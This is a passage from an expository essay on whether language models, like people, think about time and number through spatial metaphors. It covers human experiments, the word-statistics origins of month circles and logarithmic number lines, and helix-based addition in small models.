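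The reverse half has to distinguish the model's own friendly manner from its representation of a friendly person. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a single number in the activations of Qwen3.5-4B makes its replies warmer or more distant, which is a change in manner. Manner is also hard to isolate. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap, and that steering against sycophancy made replies less warm even after the researchers removed the overlap.

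Pleasantness is a more serious confound. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) note in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that people tend to call soft things kind, and that much of the difference between words on dozens of such scales comes down to a few dimensions, including good versus bad. Warm rooms and friendly people are both pleasant, so heating Maria might make her friendlier only by making her more pleasant in general.

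Testing extreme temperatures would help separate the two explanations. English speakers call an angry person heated and an indifferent one cold. If the effect comes from pleasantness, either extreme should simply make Maria less nice. If it comes from temperature, she should shout at the visitor when she is very hot and walk past when she is very cold.

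## Time: months in a circle, years on a line

English speakers describe time as movement in two ways. In "we are approaching Tuesday", the speaker moves towards a day that stays still, which linguists call the moving-ego perspective. In "Tuesday is approaching", the day moves towards a speaker who stays still, which they call the moving-time perspective. The two perspectives explain why "Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days" is ambiguous. People who take the moving-ego perspective think the meeting is now on Friday, while people who take the moving-time perspective think it is on Monday.

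Boroditsky and Ramscar (2002), in *The Roles of Body and Mind in Abstract Thought*, report that taking a flight or waiting in a lunch line changes how people think about time. They attribute this to thinking about the movement, not to the bodily experience of it. If they are right, a language model could in principle show the same effect after reading about a journey.

### Length and duration in people

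In an early experiment by Boroditsky, described in *Space for thinking* (Casasanto, 2010), people thought about a spatial scene from one perspective and then read a sentence about time. They understood the sentence more easily if it used the matching perspective. Thinking about time first did not help them with sentences about space. But the task used sentences, so the link between space and time might exist only while people use language.

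Casasanto and Boroditsky (2008) avoided this problem in *Time in the mind* with the growing lines, whose length affected judgements of duration but not the reverse. They ran six versions to rule out other explanations. In one, participants knew beforehand whether they would have to reproduce the length or the duration, so they could have ignored the other. In another, a tone sounded for as long as the line was on the screen, so participants could hear the duration as well as see it. A third replaced the line with a moving dot, whose whole path is never visible at once, and a fourth used lines that didn't move. Length affected judgements of duration significantly more than duration affected judgements of length in all six.

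But the asymmetry seems to depend on vision. Cai and Connell (2015), in *Space–time interdependence*, had 32 people hold a hidden stick between their index fingers while a note played, then reproduce either the stick's length or the note's duration. Here, duration affected judgements of length, but length had no reliable effect on judgements of duration. When people could see the sticks as well as touch them, length and duration influenced each other about equally. Cai and Connell conclude that space and time share a common format, and that the less precise perception gets distorted.

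This is a serious problem for the metaphor account, which predicts the opposite asymmetry. It also makes the direction-of-influence test harder to interpret in a model, since the model could show an asymmetry just because it encodes one domain more precisely than the other.

Differences between languages are better evidence that spatial metaphors affect how people judge time. English speakers talk about a long night, whereas Greek speakers usually say a big one. In *The long and small of it*, Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues (2026) had people compare the durations of tones and dots in their own words. English speakers used length words in 85% of their answers and words for size or amount in about 1%. In a separate task without language, people estimated how long they had seen a growing line or a container filling with water. The length of the line influenced English speakers more, and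 the fullness of the container influenced Greek speakers more. English speakers who practised talking about duration in the Greek way then performed like Greek speakers. The theory that people judge all magnitudes with a single system would not predict this difference unless language can adjust that system.

### Time that runs downwards, and a future behind

Mandarin speakers often describe earlier events as "up" and later ones as "down", so last month is "the month above". Boroditsky (2001), in *Does Language Shape Thought?*, asked whether they also think of time as vertical when using English. Twenty Mandarin speakers and 26 English speakers looked at pictures of objects arranged horizontally or vertically, then judged statements such as "March comes earlier than April". Mandarin speakers were faster after vertical pictures, and English speakers after horizontal ones.

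Other psychologists could not reproduce this. *Re-evaluating evidence for linguistic relativity* (January and Kako, 2007) reported six failed attempts, all with English speakers. *Do Chinese and English speakers think about time differently?* (Chen, 2007) also reported a failure to replicate the result. *Evidence Against Linguistic Relativity in Chinese and English* (Tse and Altarriba, 2008) found that the same kind of picture helped both groups.

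Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick (2011), in *Do English and Mandarin speakers think about time differently?*, acknowledged that follow-up studies, including some from their own laboratory, had given inconsistent results. They blamed the design of the horizontal pictures. A picture might show one worm to the left of another, but participants had to judge whether it was "ahead", which mixed up two horizontal directions.

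In their new task, participants saw two photographs of the same person or thing, such as Woody Allen at different ages, and pressed a key to say whether the second showed an earlier or a later time. For some people the two keys were side by side, and for others one was above the other. The table gives average response times.

| Position of the "earlier" key | English speakers | Mandarin speakers |
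|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,108 ms | 1,450 ms |
| Right | 1,396 ms | 1,682 ms |
| Top | 1,362 ms | 1,475 ms |
| Bottom | 1,345 ms | 1,645 ms |

Both groups were faster when "earlier" was on the left, which matches the direction they read. Only the Mandarin speakers were faster when "earlier" was at the top.

It is still unclear whether metaphors cause this difference. In a later repetition of the task, Mandarin speakers in China responded much like English speakers, whereas those in Taiwan did not. Writing direction could explain this, because text in Taiwan sometimes runs vertically. But the Mandarin speakers in the 2011 study all reported reading only horizontal text. The original experiment is weak evidence that language shapes thought about time, and the button task is somewhat better.

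In Aymara, a language of the Andes, the past is in front and the future is behind. Rafael Núñez and Eve Sweetser supported this in 2006 with evidence from speech and gesture. A common explanation is that people can see what is in front of them, and they know the past but not the future. English puts the future in front, which fits the experience of walking towards places one has yet to reach. Every human body allows both arrangements, so having a body doesn't determine which one a language uses. A model trained on text could learn the local arrangement from language, as children presumably do in part.

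### Why months form a circle

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models' activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, as do those for the months. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe could read the dates of historical events from a model's activations, along with the latitude and longitude of places. These findings may not mean that the models use the human metaphors of a year as a circle and history as a line.

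Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other are enough to produce these shapes. Their proof is about word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that learns only from these counts and gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence.

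Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from chance with the matrix

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, about 0.67 if they appear together twice that often, and about −0.67 if half that often. The matrix closely approximates log(P_ij / P_i P_j), a standard measure of word association.

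Any symmetric matrix like this one is a sum of separate patterns, which mathematicians write as

M = ΦΛΦᵀ.

Each column of Φ is a pattern that gives every word a number, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the strengths of the patterns. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training word embeddings approximately recovers the strongest patterns. Number μ in the list for word i is

W_iμ = Φ_iμ √|Λ_μμ|.

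The shape the months make therefore depends on the strongest patterns in their part of the matrix. Suppose how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. Then the entry for months i and j is C(j − i), where C is a function of the interval, and each row of the month matrix is the row above it shifted by one place.

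The patterns of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. To check this for a cosine, multiply the matrix by the wave cos(kj), where j runs over the months and the wave repeats a whole number of times a year. Writing j as i + d, the result for month i is

Σ C(d) cos(k(i + d)) = cos(ki) Σ C(d) cos(kd) − sin(ki) Σ C(d) sin(kd),

where the sums run over all the intervals d. The last sum is zero, because an interval of three months forwards cancels one of three months backwards. Only the original wave remains, multiplied by a constant, and this is exactly what makes it one of the matrix's patterns. The same argument works for the sine, with the same constant, so the waves come in pairs of equal strength.

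The slowest pair gives each month a cosine and a sine value, which complete one cycle a year. Plotting one against the other puts the months in order around a circle. The derivation requires only that December be as close to January as January is to February, and uses nothing about circular objects, the sun or the seasons.

How clearly the circle stands out depends on how quickly the association between months fades with distance. In Wikipedia, it fades roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues place the year on a scale from −1 to 1, with the two ends joined, and use

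C(Δx) = Σ exp(−|Δx + 2n| / σ),

where σ is the width and the sum runs over all whole numbers n. The sum is there because April is three months after one January and nine months before the next. With many evenly spaced points, the amplitude of the nth pair of waves is

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), where kₙ = πn.

A width of 0.5 corresponds to three months. At that width, the squared amplitude, which is proportional to the variance each pair carries, is 1/(1 + π²/4) ≈ 0.288 for the first pair and 1/(1 + π²) ≈ 0.092 for the second. The first pair therefore carries about three times as much variance as the second, and just over half of the total. If the association faded faster, with a width of 0.2, the first pair would carry less than twice as much as the second, and the circle would stand out less.

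The second pair completes two cycles a year. Adding one of its waves as a third dimension makes the circle rise and fall twice on the way round, like the edge of a Pringles crisp. Researchers had seen this shape in models before they could explain it.

### Years, maps and the problem of May

Years don't repeat, so their curve doesn't close. For a continuum with two ends, Karkada and colleagues derive waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers, and these trace an open curve. The theory also explains why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could recover dates even though the years lie on a curve. A probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. For years, the squared error of the best probe falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components it can use. The same reasoning applied to distances in two dimensions gives a map, and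 Karkada and colleagues found similar spatial patterns for American states in word embeddings and in a language model.

They tested the predictions on embeddings built from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Both produced the predicted circle of months and curve of years. The fit isn't perfect, because real text has other structure. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles cover. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more alike than the theory predicts, because the model processes years one digit at a time. The theory also predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

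May is out of place in the word embeddings because "may" is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they worked out the main directions. May is also out of place in Gemma when the prompt contains only the name of the month. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", May moves towards its proper place on the circle as the text passes through the layers. Gemma is therefore using the rest of the prompt to place May, which a fixed table of word counts cannot do. The proof doesn't cover this step. It shows that word counts are enough to produce the circle. The match with Gemma is good evidence, but not proof, that Gemma's circle has the same origin.

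### Taking the months apart

The circle does not come only from passages that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by what they describe as removing all the sentences in which two months co-occur, though in practice they edited the matrix. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and left the other entries for the 25,000 words unchanged. The embeddings, which now had 1,000 dimensions, still placed the months in a circle in the right order.

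They could do so because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Two months that share many of these neighbours end up with similar lists of numbers even if they never appear together. In another test, again with the month pairs set to zero, the months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words was not enough to recover it.

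Embeddings could reproduce the edited zeros if they had one dimension for every word, but they have far fewer, so they capture only the strongest patterns. The seasonal pattern is strong because its strength grows with the number of seasonal words, and there are many of them, whereas the edit changes only 144 entries. The circle of months therefore reflects a large part of the vocabulary, and removing calendars and lists of dates from the training data would probably not remove it.

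### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of the words that leaves their co-occurrence matrix unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. Storan and colleagues prove that the symmetries determine which patterns can appear in the embeddings, and that the text determines how strong each pattern is.

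They first recovered the circle of months from a smaller sample of Wikipedia, then turned to music. The set of 24 major and minor chords stays the same if every chord is shifted by the same number of semitones, or if every chord is turned upside down, which swaps major and minor. In 371 chorales by Bach, a matrix with exactly these two symmetries accounted for 82% of the variation in which chords appear near each other. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor, each in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The embeddings matched this prediction almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

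Their third case is the night sky. Other researchers had found that large language models place stars and constellations on a sphere, and Storan and colleagues showed that the activations also contain the finer patterns the theory predicts for a sphere. Four old stargazing guides, totaling about 131,000 words, produced a rougher version. Its average match with the true positions in the sky was 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model. A simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would close the gap.

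Storan and colleagues chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the guides' text, so they aren't evidence that such text is common. The 17 million words from Wikipedia had almost no such tendency. As with the months, the theorems are about word embeddings, and applying them to a language model is an assumption that the data support. The theory also covers only groups of words with a symmetry, which most groups don't have.

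### What a spatial metaphor for time would look like

A line or a circle inside a model is not by itself evidence of a spatial metaphor, because everything a model represents has some geometry. A spatial metaphor would reuse knowledge of physical space. The circle of months does not, since a table of word counts can produce it without any information about moving, seeing or facing in a direction.

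Karkada and colleagues suggest that such patterns, including a colour wheel for hues, are a form of perceptual grounding. That is reasonable if grounding means only that a model's representation has the same structure as perception. But the same structure can arise separately in two domains. A map of states and a line of years look alike in a model because nearby places appear together in text, and so do nearby years. Murphy proposed this kind of similarity as an alternative to metaphor.

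A direction in the model's activations that space and time share would be better evidence. Researchers could train a probe on literal descriptions of what is in front of someone and what is behind, then test whether it separates the future from the past. The descriptions would have to avoid "ahead", "behind", "forward" and "back", which English also uses for time. They should also avoid travel, because a sentence that puts a truck in front of a driver also implies that the driver will reach it later. It would be safer to describe a man who sits looking at a window, with a bookcase at his shoulder blades.

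English allows a more specific prediction. As Boroditsky pointed out in 2001, "before" means earlier in "Thursday is before Friday" but later in "the best is before us." When English speakers relate one event to another, the earlier event is in front, and when they relate an event to themselves, the future is in front. If a model represents time using spatial front and back, the probe should put Thursday in front of Friday in the first kind of sentence and the future in front of the speaker in the second. If the two domains merely have a similar order, we have no reason to expect the direction to reverse.

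Comparing languages would be another check. In Aymara, the probe should put the past in front, although there may be too little Aymara text for most models to learn the language well. English and Greek would be easier to compare. In English text, a direction for physical length should affect a model's judgements of duration more than a direction for amount does, and in Greek text it should affect them less. A model that used a single representation of magnitude would show no such difference.

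### Moving the present

Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, tested the simpler ability to judge events relative to a changing "now". They took timelines from Wikipedia, kept the dates, and replaced the names and events with labels such as S and T1 so that models couldn't rely on what they remembered. They then told the model the current time, for example 1905, and asked how close an event was to it on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving the current time along each timeline produced 19,448 questions. Another 6,100 questions gave an event as the current moment instead of a date.

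The four models were Qwen3-30B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All gave their highest ratings to events at the current time and lower ratings to more distant ones. Within 50 years of the current time, ratings fell faster with distance into the future than into the past. Beyond 50 years, Qwen's ratings stayed near zero, while Llama's and GPT-4.1-mini's fluctuated. Changing the dates in the passage but keeping the events in the same order made little difference to the ratings within 50 years.

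Zhang and Rayz call the peak around the present human-like, but they had no human participants to compare the models with. The passage included the dates, so a model could get most of the pattern by subtracting one year from another, without taking anyone's point of view. Subtraction wouldn't explain why ratings fell faster towards the future, but that difference need not involve space either. Zhang and Rayz interpret it inconsistently, first saying it shows that models understand the near past better than the near future, and later saying the reverse. The question was also confusing, since it asked how "close" an event was on a scale that ran from dissimilar to similar.

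The experiment therefore shows that models can keep track of a shifting present, which any system must do to use tenses correctly. It doesn't test whether they do so by imagining movement. To test that, the prompt should describe movement but give no dates to subtract. One version might describe a passenger whose train is pulling into a station, and another someone on the platform watching the same train arrive. After either version, the model would be told that the library has moved Thursday's talk forward a day and asked when it will take place. If the model uses space to reason about time, as people seem to, it should answer Friday more often after reading about the passenger and Wednesday more often after reading about the person on the platform.

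## Number: the mental number line and arithmetic

English speakers talk about numbers as if they had positions in space. Prices are high or low, 9 is close to 10, and people count up to a hundred and back down. Psychologists have found signs that people also think of numbers as points on a line, and Lakoff has argued that all of arithmetic grew out of bodily metaphors. Language models have learned the same phrases. Researchers have traced, almost step by step, how a few small models add two numbers, so we can compare those models' methods with the metaphors directly.

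### Small numbers on the left

In 1993 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press one of two keys to say whether a digit was odd or even. The digit's size was irrelevant to the task, but people responded faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. Psychologists call this the SNARC effect (spatial-numerical association of response codes), and the usual explanation is a mental number line with small numbers on the left. Whether a number counted as small depended on the range of digits used. People responded to 4 and 5 faster with the right hand when the digits ran from 0 to 5, and faster with the left when they ran from 4 to 9.

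The direction of the line seems to come from culture. Martin Fischer and two colleagues compared three groups in 2009. Canadians, who read words and numbers from left to right, showed the usual association of small numbers with the left. Palestinians, who read both from right to left, showed the reverse. Israelis, who read Hebrew words from right to left but numbers from left to right, showed no clear effect. The direction can also change within a single session. In a 1998 experiment by Bächtold and colleagues, people who imagined the numbers on a ruler associated small ones with the left, while people who imagined them on a clock face, where 1 to 5 are on the right, associated small ones with the right.

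In a related finding from 2003, Fischer's group reported that just seeing a digit shifts attention, so that people notice a target on the left sooner after a 1 or 2 and a target on the right sooner after an 8 or 9. Colling and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 1,105 people in 17 laboratories and found no convincing sign of the effect. The effect on key presses has held up much better, but there is now little reason to think that seeing a number automatically shifts people's attention to the left or right.

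Some of the SNARC effect may come from words. Gevers, Santens and colleagues, in *Verbal-Spatial and Visuospatial Coding of Number–Space Interactions*, found that a visual number line explains only part of it, and that people also link small numbers with the concept "left" and large ones with "right". Hutchinson and Louwerse, in *Language statistics explain the spatial-numerical association of response codes*, found that the frequencies of number words mirror the effect. If these frequencies explain the effect, a system that learns only from text could pick up the association without any experience of left and right.

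The mental number line also seems to be compressed. People take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close together, and they find 8 and 9 harder to compare than 1 and 2. Both results make sense if large numbers are closer together on the line than small ones, as on a logarithmic scale. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which young children and people with little schooling placed numbers with this spacing on a physical line. Schooling makes the spacing more even, but the compression persists when people estimate or deal with large numbers.

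### Four metaphors for arithmetic

Lakoff and Rafael Núñez applied conceptual metaphor to mathematics in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They accept that babies can distinguish very small numbers of things without metaphor, but argue that people build the rest of arithmetic from four everyday activities.

| Activity | A number is | Adding is | What it helps people picture |
|---|---|---|---|
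| Collecting objects | The size of a collection | Putting two collections together | Counting |
| Building objects | An object made of equal parts | Joining two objects | Fractions, as parts of an object |
| Using measuring sticks | The length of a stick | Laying two sticks end to end | Lengths such as √2 |
| Moving along a path | A place on the path | Walking further from the start | Zero and negative numbers |

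Some mathematicians who reviewed the book complained of mathematical errors. James Madden, who reviewed it for the American Mathematical Society in 2001, found its picture of mathematical thinking pale compared with what mathematicians actually do. Others objected to its conclusion that mathematics exists only in human minds. Even if people learn what 7 is by collecting pebbles, this doesn't settle whether 7 would be prime if there were no people.

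Murphy's objection to conceptual metaphor also applies here. Three bags of five pebbles and five bags of three look different, and someone who knows they hold the same number has learned a fact about multiplication that neither picture makes obvious. For negative numbers, Lakoff and Núñez add that multiplying by −1 is a half-turn about zero. This gives the right answers, but nothing about walking along a path suggests it. They seem to have chosen it to fit the laws of arithmetic, so those laws partly determine the metaphors.

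### Why 1 to 2 is as far as 10 to 20

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether models space numbers logarithmically, as people seem to, using mainly Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model read each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five simple sentences, such as one calling the number a quantity. Cacioli averaged the activations for each number and measured the distances between all 325 pairs.

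If the spacing were even, the distance between two numbers would depend on their difference, and 10 would be ten times as far from 20 as 1 is from 2. With logarithmic spacing, the distance is instead

d = a + b |log n₁ − log n₂|,

where a and b are constants. Since log n₁ − log n₂ is the same as log(n₁/n₂), only the ratio matters. The ratio of 2 to 1 is the same as the ratio of 20 to 10, so the two distances are equal. From 10 to 11 the ratio is only 1.1. In logarithms to base 10, that is a gap of 0.04, compared with 0.30 for a doubling, so the logarithmic gap from 1 to 2 is about seven times the gap from 10 to 11.

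Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 16 upper-half layers that Cacioli tested in each model. At Llama's best layers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while even spacing explained 14% to 32%. Cacioli found the same pattern for durations from one second to one year and for lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, also spaced numbers logarithmically.

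The results for durations and lengths are harder to interpret because the items used mixed units. Cacioli found that the models placed different durations in the same unit closer together than equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes. A model that only grouped seconds with seconds and years with years would still put the durations in roughly the right order, with short ones far from long ones. Some of the apparent logarithmic scale may therefore reflect the units.

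Cacioli also asked the models to compare quantities. Guessing would give 50%.

| Question | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers in digits, such as 47 and 83 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Two numbers in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Two durations | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Two lengths | 49.7% | 50.0% |

When the numbers were in different forms, Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities were 5% apart to 89% when one was three times the other. Cacioli estimates that Llama needs a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, which is in the human range, but the confidence interval runs from 4% to 36%. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

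Cacioli concludes that a model can have orderly geometry for durations and lengths and still be unable to compare them. But comparing "1 year" with "200 days" also requires converting the units. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in a single unit if the models treated units separately, but decided not to because the models were performing at chance anyway. That is a poor reason, because trouble with units could have caused this. Mistral's failure with plain digits is better evidence for the conclusion. Its logarithmic geometry for numbers was as consistent as Llama's, but it answered according to the position of the options.

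Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap in seven small models. They asked the models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, but a linear probe on their activations identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, including the conversion between notations, but the models failed to use it in their answers. GPT-4.1, a larger model that the researchers couldn't probe, scored 94%. Further training on the task raised the small models' average accuracy to 92%, so they mostly needed training in turning what they had represented into an answer.

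### Which layers matter, and why the scale is logarithmic

Cacioli tested whether Llama and Mistral use the logarithmic geometry by finding a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number and pushing the activations along it while the model compared quantities. At layer 5 of Llama, where the geometry was weaker, the push changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, four times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of random directions. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral, where the push had 2.9 times the effect of random directions in an early layer and 2.3 times in a later one.

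The clearest geometry is therefore a poor guide to where a model compares numbers. However, the experiment does not show that layer 23 ignores the size of numbers. Each activation vector has 4,096 coordinates and Cacioli used only 26 numbers, so many directions would fit them perfectly, and the layer may use one that Cacioli didn't try.

Cacioli explains the logarithmic scale by how often numbers appear in text. If a system has limited room, it does best to give more of it to common values, which it must distinguish more often. Suppose that the number n appears with a frequency proportional to 1/n, and that the system spaces numbers in proportion to their frequency. The distance from a to b is then

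∫ dn/n = log b − log a,

with the integral running from a to b, which is exactly the logarithmic scale.

In six million whole numbers from web pages, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as 1/n^0.77, more slowly than 1/n. The same calculation gives a distance between a and b proportional to b^0.23 − a^0.23, which would make the gap from 10 to 20 about 1.7 times the gap from 1 to 2. In the models, the two gaps were within a few percent of each other. Cacioli considers the frequencies close enough to 1/n to support the explanation, but this simple version predicts less compression than the models show.

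A control experiment rules out the cruder explanation that models simply place common words near other common words. Cacioli replaced the numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency, and the distances between the nouns followed their meanings and had little to do with how common they were. Testing the main explanation would require training a model on text in which large numbers are as common as small ones, and nobody seems to have done this.

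### Lines, circles and strings of digits

Other researchers have described number representations differently. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes and concluded that models represent numbers on an evenly spaced scale. Levy and Geva found that models represent each digit on its own circle, so 347 is encoded as a 3, a 4 and a 7 rather than as a single amount. These accounts can be compatible, since activations have thousands of dimensions and can hold several codes at once. A logarithmic scale can also look evenly spaced over a short range, where its curve is nearly straight.

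The measured scale also depends on the method. AlQuabeh and colleagues reduced the activations to a single line in two ways and measured how the steps between 10, 100, 1,000 and so on grew along it. A growth factor of 1 means the steps are equal and the scale is logarithmic, while a factor of 10 means it is linear. For Mistral, the factor was 1.05, almost perfectly logarithmic, along the line on which the activations varied most. It was about 15, with a large margin of error, along the line that best predicted the numbers' values.

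Their control experiment, which replaced the numbers with random letter strings of increasing length, also raises doubt about whether some models order numbers by size. In Pythia 2.8B, the strings formed a line nearly as orderly as the numbers did, with almost the same compression (0.53 and 0.54). Larger numbers have more digits, so this model's apparent number line may mostly reflect length.

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how similar two numbers were, for every pair from 0 to 999. The answers reflected both the size of the numbers and their digits. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the answers. The number of digits one would have to change, insert or delete to turn one number into the other explained 21%. By that measure, 100 is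 very close to 200. The two measures together explained 73%. When the prompt marked the numbers as integers, the share that digits alone explained fell to 16%, and when it marked them as strings of characters, the share rose to 31%.

The representation of a number also changes with the task. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) collected activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums, number order, and odd and prime numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math, the activations for most pairs of tasks varied along largely different directions, but the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another. After rotating and rescaling the arrangements to match, the researchers found an average mismatch of 0.010, compared with at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers.

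Hu's team also found a direction in Qwen2.5-Math that separates odd from even numbers and is almost at right angles to the direction for size (88.8°). The direction for prime numbers was closer to the one for size (68.8°), which makes sense because primes become rarer among larger numbers. The study covers only nine numbers, and the tasks about odd and prime numbers fit the common arrangement less well. Still, these results are a reason to be careful with the phrase "the model's number line", since the model may have the same line in several places and use a different one for each task.

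### Left and right in an older model

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) tested for the SNARC effect in text-davinci-003, an early model from the GPT-3.5 family. Because the model has no hands to respond with, the researchers told it to answer with the words "left" and "right". They also put spaces between the letters of each number word, because otherwise the model put too much probability on one answer for any difference to show. The table gives the average probability it assigned to the correct response.

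| Task | Small goes with left, large with right | Small goes with right, large with left |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number larger or smaller than 5? | 91% | 74% |
| Is the number odd or even? | 68% | 82% |
| Odd or even, with a question about size in the prompt | 89% | 45% |

The model did better with the human arrangement when the prompt mentioned size. It did better with the reverse arrangement in the plain odd-or-even task, where the human effect is most striking because size is irrelevant to the answer. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from one model tested on eight number words in many nearly identical prompts.

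The link between small numbers and "left" could come from descriptions of rulers, charts and number lines that increase from left to right, although the researchers found it hard to imagine how it could appear in training text. The model may also have read about the SNARC effect itself. The same paper reports that the model, like people, was more confident about which of two numbers was larger when the numbers were further apart. But when judging the order of months, it was more confident about neighbouring months.

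Nobody seems to have published the same left-right test on current models. A new version should use the plain odd-or-even task and compare prompts in English and Arabic. If the association comes from descriptions of how people write and draw, its direction should depend on the language.

### Adding by turning

The work on comparison leaves open how models calculate. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a combination of a itself and a set of waves,

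cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of waves places the numbers around a circle, and T is how many numbers make one full turn. When T = 10, 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point on the circle. Adding the straight part, a, stretches each circle into a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

A model that represents numbers as angles on a circle can add them by rotating. To add 48 to 27, it starts at the angle for 27 and rotates by the angle for 48.

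| Numbers in the circle | Angle for 27 | Angle for 48 | Total, leaving out full turns | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | It ends in 75 |

The largest circle would be enough by itself if the model could read it precisely, but 74, 75 and 76 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would give the wrong answer. The circle of ten separates neighbouring numbers by 36°, and the circle of two puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides. On the circle of ten, adding 7 and 8 gives 5, and the largest circle supplies the tens, so no step corresponds to carrying a 1.

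A network stores sines and cosines rather than angles, so it would have to turn by multiplying. The standard formula is

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

On the largest circle, 27 has cosine −0.125 and sine 0.992, and 48 has cosine −0.992 and sine 0.125. The formula for the cosine of the sum subtracts the product of the sines from the product of the cosines. Both products are 0.124, so the cosine is 0. The matching formula for the sine gives −1, so the angle is 270°, or 75 hundredths of a turn.

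To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced that number's activations. Using the real activations for the right number raised the model's score for the right answer by 8.3. Using only their fitted helix raised it by 7.2, and using the helix's circles without its straight part raised it by 6.8. A smooth curve with no circles raised it by 3.1. They also found that middle layers copy both numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

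They could not find the multiplication itself, and the helix worked less well for other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. Other models must add somewhat differently. Gemma 2, for example, splits numbers into single digits, so it also has to combine them.

Cacioli's results don't rule out circles like these. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if the logarithmic scale fitted badly, and it fitted well, so he never ran the search. But a circle can account for little of the overall distance between numbers even when a model relies mainly on it to add.

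### Where the circles come from

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. The count has these waves presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. Finding the waves in a model therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful about numbers.

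The researchers tested usefulness by training probes to predict the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer (the design behind most current models) scored 85 for division by 10. An older kind of network trained on the same text had a stronger wave with period 10 but scored at chance, because other differences between the numbers obscured the wave. When the researchers replaced each number in the training text with a random one, keeping how often each number appeared overall, the transformer still had the waves, but the probes fell to chance. The model needs to be trained on numbers in their real contexts to arrange them usefully. Training on addition can also produce the useful arrangement, at least when the numbers are long enough for the model to split them into several tokens.

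This extends the finding by Karkada and colleagues that word statistics are enough to produce a circle for the months of the year. For numbers, how often each one appears in text is enough to produce the waves, but not the arrangement needed for calculation.

### August as the number eight

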